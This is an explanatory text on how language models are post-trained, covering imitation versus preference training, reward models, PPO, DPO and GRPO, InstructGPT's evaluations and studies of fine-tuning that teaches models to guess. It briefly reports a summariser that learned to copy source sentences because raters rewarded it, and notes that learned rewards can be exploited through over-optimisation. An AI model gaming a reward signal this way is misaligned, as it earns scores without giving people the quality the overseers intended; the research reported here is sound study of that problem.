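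The feedback-trained models also did well on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, although they had trained only on Reddit posts. The table gives contractors' average ratings.

| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Quality (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with worked examples, 6.7 billion weights | 142 | 4.60 |
| The same model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
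| The same model with preference training on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| The same model fine-tuned on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries from the news sites | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5 fine-tuned on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

A model trained to imitate Reddit summaries was slightly worse at summarizing news than a base model prompted with worked examples. Preference training on the same Reddit posts brought it close to a model trained on news, though the preference-trained model's summaries were little more than half as long.

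The last row is strong evidence for the point about poor demonstrations. Contractors preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summaries researchers had been using as training targets. Length explains some of this preference, but contractors would still slightly prefer the first three sentences if they were as short as the references. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where the difference was large. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because the news site had written it for readers who had already seen the headline. In 10, it contained information that was not in the article. A model that imitates such summaries well will learn to add information of its own.

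"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also compared the reward model with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The researchers generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post with a supervised model and kept the one with the highest score. Quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, when they scored summaries with ROUGE instead of a reward model. ROUGE also agreed with contractors' choices only about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from supervised models, and about 50% of the time on pairs from the feedback-trained model, which is no better than guessing.

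Likelihood was a poor measure of summary quality. On pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-weight supervised model, contractors preferred the summary with the higher probability under that model only 54% of the time. On pairs from the feedback-trained model, the figure was 47%. The reward model's preferences matched the contractors' 70% and 62% of the time, respectively, close to the rates at which contractors agreed with one another. The summary with the higher likelihood was also the shorter one at least 70% of the time, so a bias towards short summaries explains some of likelihood's poor performance.

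The difference between 61% and 43% reflects better data as well as a different training objective. The supervised models learned from summaries by ordinary Reddit users, while the feedback came from contractors whom the researchers had trained, and took thousands of hours to collect. For a fair test, the researchers would have had to pay the same contractors to spend the same time writing good summaries, and then fine-tune a model on those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say it would have been too expensive.

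### Ranked and right-or-wrong judgements

Training on preferences helps more with some kinds of task than with others. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) compared imitation with preference modelling, using models with 13 million to 52 billion weights. Each training case was a pair of texts, one better than the other. The imitation model trained only on the better text, and ranked the texts in each new pair by the average log probability it gave their tokens. The preference model trained on both texts and learned to give the better one a higher score.

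"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" compares preference models with imitation learning on nine datasets. In three of them, answers can be better or worse by degrees, as in the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, while in the other six, answers are simply right or wrong. Preference models did much better than imitation on the three ranked datasets, and their lead often grew with model size. The two methods differed little on the right-or-wrong datasets.

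One of the right-or-wrong tests used about 500,000 Python functions from public code. Models wrote new versions of each function from its description, and existing tests showed which versions worked. For each function in a separate test set, Askell and colleagues generated 100 versions and ranked them with both methods. The top-ranked version was correct about equally often with either method.

Askell and colleagues find the pattern fairly intuitive. When some answers are better than others, training by imitation means either using only the best examples, which leaves little data, or imitating many that are worse. This problem doesn't arise when every correct answer is equally good, because all of them can serve as demonstrations.

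There are reasons not to rely heavily on this distinction. The imitation models were unusually strong on code because their earlier training included a lot of Python. Askell and colleagues note that an experiment with mathematics problems, which used thousands of times less data, had a different result. Their grouping is also debatable. HellaSwag labels one ending of each paragraph as correct, but they count it as ranked because the other endings are only less sensible. The experiment also measured how well models choose between texts, not how well they write.

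### Correct answers that teach guessing

A different objection applies even when every demonstration is correct. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, raised it in an April 2023 talk, which Berkeley News published as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported his main example. Suppose the training data includes a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". If the base model has already learned this, training teaches it to give answers it has learned. If it hasn't, training teaches it to produce a plausible title without having learned whether it is right.

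People who write demonstrations can't see what a model knows, so they can't easily avoid such cases. Schulman expected the problem to be worse when a small model copies a larger one that knows more, as in Alpaca. Alpaca did make up facts more often than the model it copied, although it was also much smaller.

In the blog post *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) takes up the argument about unknown facts and considers two others. One is that imitation penalizes a model for good answers that are worded differently from the example. This doesn't convince him, because supervised fine-tuning works well in practice. The other is that demonstrations only show what is right, while a model that tries its own answers can also learn what is wrong. He gives this more weight, but thinks the argument about unknown facts is the one that makes reinforcement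 learning necessary for questions of fact.

With reinforcement learning, a model that makes up answers will mostly be wrong and get low scores, so it should learn to rely on what it knows or decline to answer. Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know", and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. With scores of 1, 0 and −3, for example, a model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) if it answers. This is positive only if p is above 0.75, so a model that maximises its score will answer only when it is fairly sure.

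Developers did not do preference training this way at the time. According to The Decoder, Schulman said that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better but not by how much, and that raters often lacked the information to check a claim. Readers of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's own tests of InstructGPT, the supervised model made things up less often than the one with preference training. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model. The argument is therefore a good case for a reward that checks facts, but a weaker one for training on what raters like.

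Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the claim about imitation directly. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out which facts the model could already recall, they prompted it with each question alongside ten different sets of worked examples and took 17 answers with each set. If all 170 answers were wrong, they counted the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

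The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and learning them made it worse at questions it could previously answer. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the effect with a fitted formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer in training, and U is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned to answer. Each tenth of the training set that consists of learned unknown facts therefore lowers the score by about 0.8 points.

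Training on unknown facts alone did much more damage. When training stopped at the best point, the model still answered 95.6% of the questions it had reliably got right before training, but after 50 passes through the data this fell to 55.8%. Training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were not in the training data, which supports the idea that the model had learned a general habit of guessing.

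Stopping early prevented most of the harm in this experiment, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then, but it may not be enough in general. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made up people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major, and taught their models some of these facts before fine-tuning. When all the facts of one type in the fine-tuning data were new, such as every person's major, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half after only three passes. Accuracy on the other types fell less.

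A small amount of data did a lot of damage when every fact of a given type was new. Mixing in known facts of the same type greatly reduced the harm. Dang and colleagues found that after training on new facts, the model paid less attention to the person's name in the question, which would explain why it gave answers not tied to any particular person. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored the attention and much of the accuracy. Most of these experiments used a model with 1.5 billion weights, but the researchers also ran the main ones on models with up to 32 billion.

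The problem remained when Dang and colleagues trained all of a model's weights, although one of Goldberg's readers had suggested that the model would then learn the new facts and the problem would disappear. Both studies show that imitation can teach a model to guess, but neither used reinforcement learning, so they did not test whether rewards would do better.

### Filtering the data and selecting answers

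Supervised training can avoid some of these problems if developers choose the answers more carefully. Gekhman and colleagues tried removing facts the base model didn't know from the training data. This prevented most of the decline in accuracy during long training, but made almost no difference when training was stopped early. They report that Meta used the same idea for its Llama 3 models, choosing instruction data that matched what the base model knew.

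They also kept the unknown questions but replaced the answers with "I don't know". When half the facts in the training set were unknown, the model trained on the original answers attempted every test question and got 43.0% right. The model trained to say "I don't know" attempted 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Of all the questions, it got about 36% right and about 22% wrong, compared with 57% wrong for the first model. Many users would prefer the second model, and training it needed no reinforcement learning.

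This weakens Goldberg's claim that supervised training can't solve the problem, though the method takes a lot of computation. His argument depends on developers not knowing what a model knows, and Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to find out for their dataset. Their method also relies on short answers that software can check. A long answer may contain dozens of facts, and the model may know only some of them.

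Filtering out poor demonstrations has similar limits. If 20 of every 100 demonstrations are poor, and a reviewer removes 15 of those along with 8 of the good ones, then 5 of the remaining 77 are poor, or about 6%. This is a big improvement, but someone has to judge every demonstration, and the model still can't learn to do better than the best of them.

Selecting from a model's own answers can improve results further. Stiennon and colleagues had a supervised model write several summaries and kept the one the reward model scored highest. If a model writes poor answers a fifth of the time and produces four answers to a question, all four will be poor only 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time, provided the answers are independent and the judge makes no mistakes. Real reward models make many mistakes, but when this method and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, people judged the summaries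 to be about equally good.

Stiennon and colleagues made this selection while the model was in use, which requires generating many answers for each one the user sees. A developer could instead fine-tune the model on the selected answers with the ordinary loss. But this would not be pure imitation, because the selection depends on a judge of the model's answers. Goldberg counts any method that uses an outside score as reinforcement learning, whatever its algorithm, so he would consider this a form of the reinforcement learning he recommends.

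### When reinforcement learning can beat likelihood

It is not obvious why reinforcement learning should help a developer who already has people's comparisons of answers. The simplest approach would be to adjust the model directly to make the preferred answers more probable than the rejected ones. Training a reward model for reinforcement learning first can only lose information from the comparisons, and the model's own samples contain no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two approaches lead to the same model under ideal conditions.

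The proof uses the fact that a language model can itself serve as a reward model, with the log probability of an answer as its reward. Reinforcement learning that also rewards variety has an exact solution:

p(answer) = exp(reward) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is the log of the original model's probability, the exponential undoes the logarithm. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.6 gets a reward of −0.51, and exp(−0.51) is 0.6. Using a reward therefore doesn't change the result, as long as the reward model and the language model can represent the same preferences and training finds the best solution for both.

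One recent method trains a model on pairs of answers, treating a person's answer as preferred and the model's own as rejected. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simple version of this method changes the weights, on average, in exactly the same way as supervised fine-tuning. Using the model's own answers as rejected examples is therefore not enough to improve on imitation.

They also doubt the usual argument that a model learns from its own samples how to recover from mistakes. A language model can add tokens but can't delete them, so it is unclear how it would recover. This counts against the third reason Stiennon and colleagues gave, or at least against the idea that reinforcement learning solves the problem.

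In practice, however, training a reward model first does help. Swamy and colleagues trained two summarisers on the Reddit comparisons, using the same algorithm and settings. They trained one directly on the human comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the summariser write 25 summaries of each post, scored these with the reward model, and trained the summariser to prefer the highest-scoring summary to the lowest-scoring one. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second method's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the comparisons or only a fraction.

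Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to find a model that scores well by that rule. A model trained directly has to learn the harder skill of writing from the same data. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the summariser picked the best summaries about as well as one of the same size. Using almost three times as many posts for reinforcement learning barely helped, so its advantage did not come simply from having more samples.

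If this explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, the advantage shrank to about 1 point. It disappeared when they used ROUGE-L instead of preferences to decide which summary was better. A judge would need the reference summary to predict a ROUGE-L score exactly, and a model that had the reference summary could write it out. The explanation would also fit the code results of Askell and colleagues if telling whether a function works by reading it is nearly as hard as writing a working one.

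These tests all used summarisation, and Swamy and colleagues describe their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it. The explanation also implies that the advantage should disappear with enough comparisons, since the model could then learn to write well directly. Both methods learned from human preferences in the main experiments, so the results don't show whether a developer with a fixed budget should pay people to compare answers or to write better ones.

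## How models are trained on human preference comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a program to act in ways that earn a high reward. The reward is hard to calculate for a goal such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, which people can recognise but can't easily express as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips and choose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions supplied the reward. Training the robot to do a backflip took about an hour of a person's time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions, and judging all of them would have been far too expensive.

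Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2. People chose the best of four continuations of a story. After 5,000 choices, the model could write happier or more vivid continuations, and people preferred these to the original model's at least 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. With 60,000 choices, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and did so 98% of the time on news articles. Raters still preferred its news summaries to the human-written references 84% of the time. They had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. In its later projects, OpenAI worked closely with the people who compared answers.

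### Prompts and demonstrations for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues used this method to train InstructGPT on the much wider range of requests that OpenAI's customers make. The training had three steps, and the table shows where the prompts for each came from.

| Step | Prompts by contractors | Prompts by customers | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
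| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Customers did not often send instructions to the original GPT-3, so contractors wrote the first prompts. Customers' requests to early versions of InstructGPT then became prompts for later ones.

The contractors wrote less than the number of demonstrations suggests. For some prompts, they wrote one instruction with several inputs and answers, and the researchers turned each set into several training cases by varying the worked examples. The demonstrations for contractors' prompts were also short, averaging 38 tokens, compared with 88 for customers' prompts.

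OpenAI selected about 40 contractors by testing how well they recognised sensitive content, how closely their rankings matched the researchers', and how well they answered sensitive requests. Of the 19 who replied to a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their training fits the model to the preferences of these contractors and the researchers who instructed them, not to human values in general.

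In the first step, they trained on the demonstrations for 16 passes. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass, but further passes still improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. This supports Stiennon and colleagues' earlier finding that likelihood is a poor measure of quality. For reinforcement learning, they started from a version trained for only two passes on the demonstrations, mixed with some of GPT-3's original training text.

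### Turning rankings into a reward

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 answers give 6 comparisons and 9 answers give 36. This saves contractors a lot of reading, but the pairs from one ranking are closely related. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from different rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs. Processing all the pairs from each prompt together prevented the overfitting.

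The reward model is a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights. GPT-3's last layer produces the probabilities of the next token, and the reward model has a layer in its place that outputs a single number, the score r. The loss for a pair of answers is

−log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_w is the score of the answer the contractor preferred, and r_l is the score of the other one. The function σ turns the gap r_w − r_l into a predicted probability that a person will prefer the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training therefore increases the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones and makes the largest corrections where the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

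Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A reward gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

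The formula assumes that all the answers to a prompt lie on one scale. If answer A scores 1 point more than B, and B scores 1 point more than C, then A scores 2 points more than C, which predicts that 88% of people prefer A to C. A single scale also can't represent two groups with opposite tastes. If half the raters like brief answers and half like long ones, the reward model can only learn to score the two kinds equally.

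To check that the reward model had not just learned the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of the group left out, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

The highest accuracy a reward model could reach depends on why the contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. If all the pairs are about equally hard and each person picks the better answer 84% of the time, two people agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time, and a model that always picked the better answer would match a person's choice 84% of the time. If instead everyone agrees on 45% of the pairs and opinion is evenly split on the rest, two people still agree about 73% of the time, but no model could predict more than about 73% of the choices. The reward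 model may therefore have been about 14 points below the highest possible accuracy, as in the first case, or almost at it, as in the second.

### The objective and its penalty

In the third step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person judges these answers. Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

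E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

E is an average, x is a prompt, and y is an answer the model wrote. π(y|x) is the probability the current model gives to that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under a fixed reference model, here the supervised model. z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text. The constants β and γ weight the second and third terms.

The term with β is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of this log ratio. For InstructGPT, β was 0.02. If each token in a 100-token answer is 1.5 times as probable as under the reference model, the log ratio is 100 × 0.405 = 40.5 and the penalty is 0.81. The change is worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than 0.81.

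The penalty is needed because the reward model learned mostly from answers by supervised models. Its scores may be unreliable for very different text, and a model that optimises them too hard can end up writing worse answers. In the story experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, people judged only the style of a continuation, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. The penalty also preserves variety, since a model that always gave the same answer would be very different from the reference model.

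The term with γ is ordinary next-token prediction. Ouyang and colleagues added it because their first runs lowered the model's scores on some existing tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They set γ to 27.8 and used eight passages of pretraining text for every answer the model wrote.

### Proximal policy optimisation

Supervised fine-tuning has a target for every token, but here the reward model gives only one score for the whole answer. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, and here it is the language model choosing tokens. One round of training goes as follows:

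1. The software draws 512 prompts, and the language model writes an answer to each.
2. The reward model scores the answers, and the software subtracts the KL penalty.
3. Another network, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The software uses these estimates to work out each token's advantage, which is how much better the result was than expected.
4. Gradient steps make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

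InstructGPT went through about 500 rounds, or 256,000 answers, which is about eight for each prompt.

The fourth step can go wrong if it changes the model too much, because the answers come from the model as it was at the start of the round. PPO therefore maximises this quantity for each token:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

A is the advantage, and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function replaces any value of ρ outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2. With that value, if a token's probability was 0.10 when the model wrote the answer, the objective stops increasing once the probability rises to 0.12 for a positive advantage or falls to 0.08 for a negative one. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a change in the wrong direction still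 lowers it by the full amount.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best version that used a KL penalty instead and −0.39 for the version with neither clipping nor a penalty.

That penalty measured the change from one round to the next, whereas the KL penalty in InstructGPT's objective measures the total distance from the supervised model. InstructGPT needed both kinds of limit because clipping alone would still let a token's probability grow by a factor of about 1.2 per round, or about 6 over ten rounds.

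### The best model under the penalty

PPO improves the model gradually, but there is also an exact formula for the model it is trying to reach. Without the pretraining term, the objective for a single prompt is

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Since r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

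The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper distribution, π*. The objective is then −β times the KL divergence between π and π*, plus the constant β log Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are identical. The best model is therefore π* itself:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

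The best model multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Suppose there are only two answers, equally likely under the reference model, and one has a reward 1 point higher. With β = 1, the better answer becomes e^1 ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other, so the model produces it 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it becomes e^10 ≈ 22,000 times as likely, so the model produces it more than 99.9% of the time.

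With β = 1, the model in this example gives each answer as often as people prefer it. With a much smaller β, such as InstructGPT's 0.02, the best model almost always gives the majority's choice, even though 27% of people prefer the other answer.

The reference model still matters. If it gives the better answer a probability of only 0.01%, the best model with β = 0.1 gives that answer 69% of the time. An answer that the reference model would never give still has a probability of 0. The formula from Swamy and colleagues, exp(reward)/Z, is the special case where β is 1 and the reference model treats all answers as equally likely.

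No one can calculate Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Training also stops before it reaches the best model. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward for a small model and found that their model's reward was still well below that after 2 million samples, though more training largely closed the gap. InstructGPT trained on about an eighth as many answers, so it was probably much less one-sided than the formula implies.

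### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula in the other direction. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

If a model is the best one for some reward, its probabilities therefore reveal that reward, except for the unknown Z. But Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out in the gap r_w − r_l. Putting this gap into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

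−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The loss depends only on the probabilities that two language models assign to existing answers, so a developer can minimise it by gradient descent on a fixed set of comparisons, much as in supervised fine-tuning. Training requires no separate reward model or value function, and the model doesn't have to generate any answers during it.

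When training starts, the model is identical to the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The gap is then 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, which corresponds to a predicted 53% chance that the preferred answer is chosen, and the loss falls to 0.63. For that chance to reach 73%, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities would have to grow to about 22,000 times its starting value. If both answers have 100 tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of each token in the preferred answer by about 5% and lower that of each token in the rejected answer by about 5%.

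Each DPO update aims to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. In their tests on summaries and short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO did as well as PPO or better.

The main weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the two answers in each pair. The loss can fall even when both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls more. The lost probability then goes to other answers, possibly ones that no one has judged. With reinforcement learning, the model would tend to produce such answers during training, and the reward model would score them.

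*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, cites a proof that the DPO loss has solutions that the RLHF objective does not. It also reports that, in a test on dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the answers of a PPO-trained model to those of a DPO-trained one. This result fits what Swamy and colleagues found with summaries.

### Comparisons without human judges

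DPO has nevertheless become a standard choice for open models because it is much easier to use. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes preference training as one of three parts of post-training. The others are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on whether an answer passes an automatic check.

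OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, open models from the Allen Institute for AI, were trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, went through its main reinforcement learning stage before DPO, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). PPO is still used, but not always to train on preferences. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of OLMo 2 used PPO in the last stage, with a rule-based checker in place of the reward model.

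The comparisons increasingly come from models. In an early example, Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers train on the results. This needs much less human labelling, but *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) points out that the model's behaviour depends on the quality of the principles. The developers of OLMo 2 instead had a strong model compare the answers of several others.

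*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an even simpler method. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering, the developers took the preferred answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. They did not check which answer was better, and relied on the larger model usually being right.

A 7-billion-weight model averaged 70.3 on ten tests after supervised fine-tuning. More fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's answers alone lowered the average to 64.5, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The model could therefore learn from the difference between a good answer and a bad one even when imitating the good answer no longer helped. The gains were mainly in mathematics and code. On IFEval, which tests checkable constraints, the score fell from 79.7 to 75.2, and the developers relied on the last stage of training to improve it.

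*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses two sets of 125,000 pairs for the version that answers without reasoning first. The first set was made in the same way, and the second consists of answers from 23 open models, judged by GPT-4.1.

Olmo 3 also uses a judging model in its last stage. For open-ended conversation, Qwen3-32B gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The training algorithm is based on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't need a value function. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score to get its advantage. If three answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their advantages are 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The developers also dropped the KL penalty to allow larger changes, and report that this did not make training unstable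 or lead to over-optimisation.

Other developers have kept a separate reward model. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe training an open base model at Amazon in eight stages, ending with RLHF. They chose GRPO over DPO so that the reward would apply to the model's own answers rather than to a fixed dataset. They put RLHF last to limit how long the model trains on a learned reward, which is easier to exploit than an automatic check.

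Chang and colleagues scored answers with an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, instead of hiring people to compare them. They took their 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that includes human preferences, but used those preferences only to analyse the data. Answers had become longer in earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, so the researchers also reduced the scores of answers that were too long. They left out prompts with complex constraints because the reward model could not reliably detect whether an answer met those constraints.

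This stage raised the model's win rate against an early version of GPT-4 from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Because models provided both the training reward and the test judgments, the gains are only indirect evidence that people would prefer the new answers.

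## InstructGPT compared with prompting and task-based instruction tuning

By early 2022, few-shot prompting, training on task collections and preference training had each improved on a base model, but researchers had tested them on different models and tasks. Ouyang and colleagues compared all three on GPT-3, using requests from OpenAI's customers, and asked people which answers were better.

### Six versions of GPT-3

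The main comparison used six versions of the 175-billion-weight model:

- plain GPT-3, which received only the customer's request
- GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix in front of the request
- GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN's data
- GPT-3 fine-tuned on the data for T0++, the largest version of T0's collection
- a supervised model, which is GPT-3 fine-tuned on the contractors' demonstrations
- InstructGPT, which also had preference training

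To find the prefix, two of the researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 and wrote their two best candidates. The winning prefix was the one for which the reward model scored GPT-3's answers highest. The same prefix went in front of every request, so it could only show GPT-3 how to follow instructions in general. A user who wrote examples for each task might have got better answers.

FLAN's data has 1.2 million entries and T0++'s has 96 million, which the researchers cut to about a million. They saved versions of each model during training and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Both chosen versions had seen 896,000 entries. FLAN's score had stopped rising after about 400,000, so more training would probably not have helped. The reward model was trained on judgments from the contractors who would judge the answers, so using its scores to choose the prefix and the two models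 made these baselines stronger.

The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Contractors ranked the answers, rated each from 1 to 7, and noted faults such as ignoring a constraint.

### Which answers people preferred

Ouyang and colleagues report two sets of win rates, one comparing InstructGPT directly with another version and one comparing each version with the supervised model. They chose the supervised model as the baseline because it was near the middle of the range. The margins of error are between 2 and 4 points.

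| Version of GPT-3 | How often people preferred InstructGPT to it | How often people preferred it to the supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85% | – |
| With the few-shot prefix | 71% | – |
| Fine-tuned on T0++'s data | 79% | 26.8% |
| Fine-tuned on FLAN's data | 78% | 29.8% |
| InstructGPT | – | 73.4% |

The figures in one column can't be calculated from those in the other. InstructGPT's odds of beating the supervised model were 73.4 to 26.6, or 2.8 to 1, and the supervised model's odds of beating the FLAN version were 2.4 to 1. If answer quality lay on a single scale, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, multiplying these odds would give InstructGPT odds of 6.5 to 1 of beating the FLAN version, a win rate of 87%, but its actual win rate was 78%.

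The FLAN and T0 versions, fine-tuned on almost a million task entries, scored about the same on these requests as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prefix. On the scale from 1 to 7, they scored higher than plain GPT-3 and lower than the supervised model. Preference training mattered more than size, since people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of plain GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large.

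### What the customers asked for

The supervised model, the FLAN version and the T0 version all started from GPT-3 and were trained on example answers, so the gap between them comes mainly from their data. The supervised model was trained on only 12,725 prompts, about a seventieth as many as the other two, but its data was much closer to what customers wanted. The table shows how contractors classified the customers' prompts in the reward model's data.

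| Type of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Generating text | 45.6% |
| Open questions | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarisation | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Questions about a given text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

Typical requests were for a short story about a bear that goes to the beach, or for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Task collections contain far more classification and question answering, because researchers built most of the underlying datasets around answers that software can score. Ouyang and colleagues add that the inputs in these datasets lack the variety that real users provide.

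The InstructGPT paper describes the FLAN and T0 versions as "slightly worse" than the supervised model, but people preferred the supervised model's answers at least 70% of the time. This lead is nearly as large as InstructGPT's lead over the supervised model, so for these requests, the choice of data mattered about as much as adding preference training.

The supervised model had some advantage in this test because some of its training prompts came from other customers, and contractors had written others to match uses that people described when they applied for access. The result shows that FLAN and T0 covered these requests poorly, not that they are poor training data for classification or reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a model meant for the broadest range of instructions should train on both kinds of data.

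The mix of requests also reflects who had access at the time. The prompts came from a web page for trying out the models, and most users had come off a waiting list that started with OpenAI employees. Today's users seem to want something different. *Olmo 3* cites a 2025 study that found people mostly use language models for general tasks such as getting advice and recalling information.

### What preference training added

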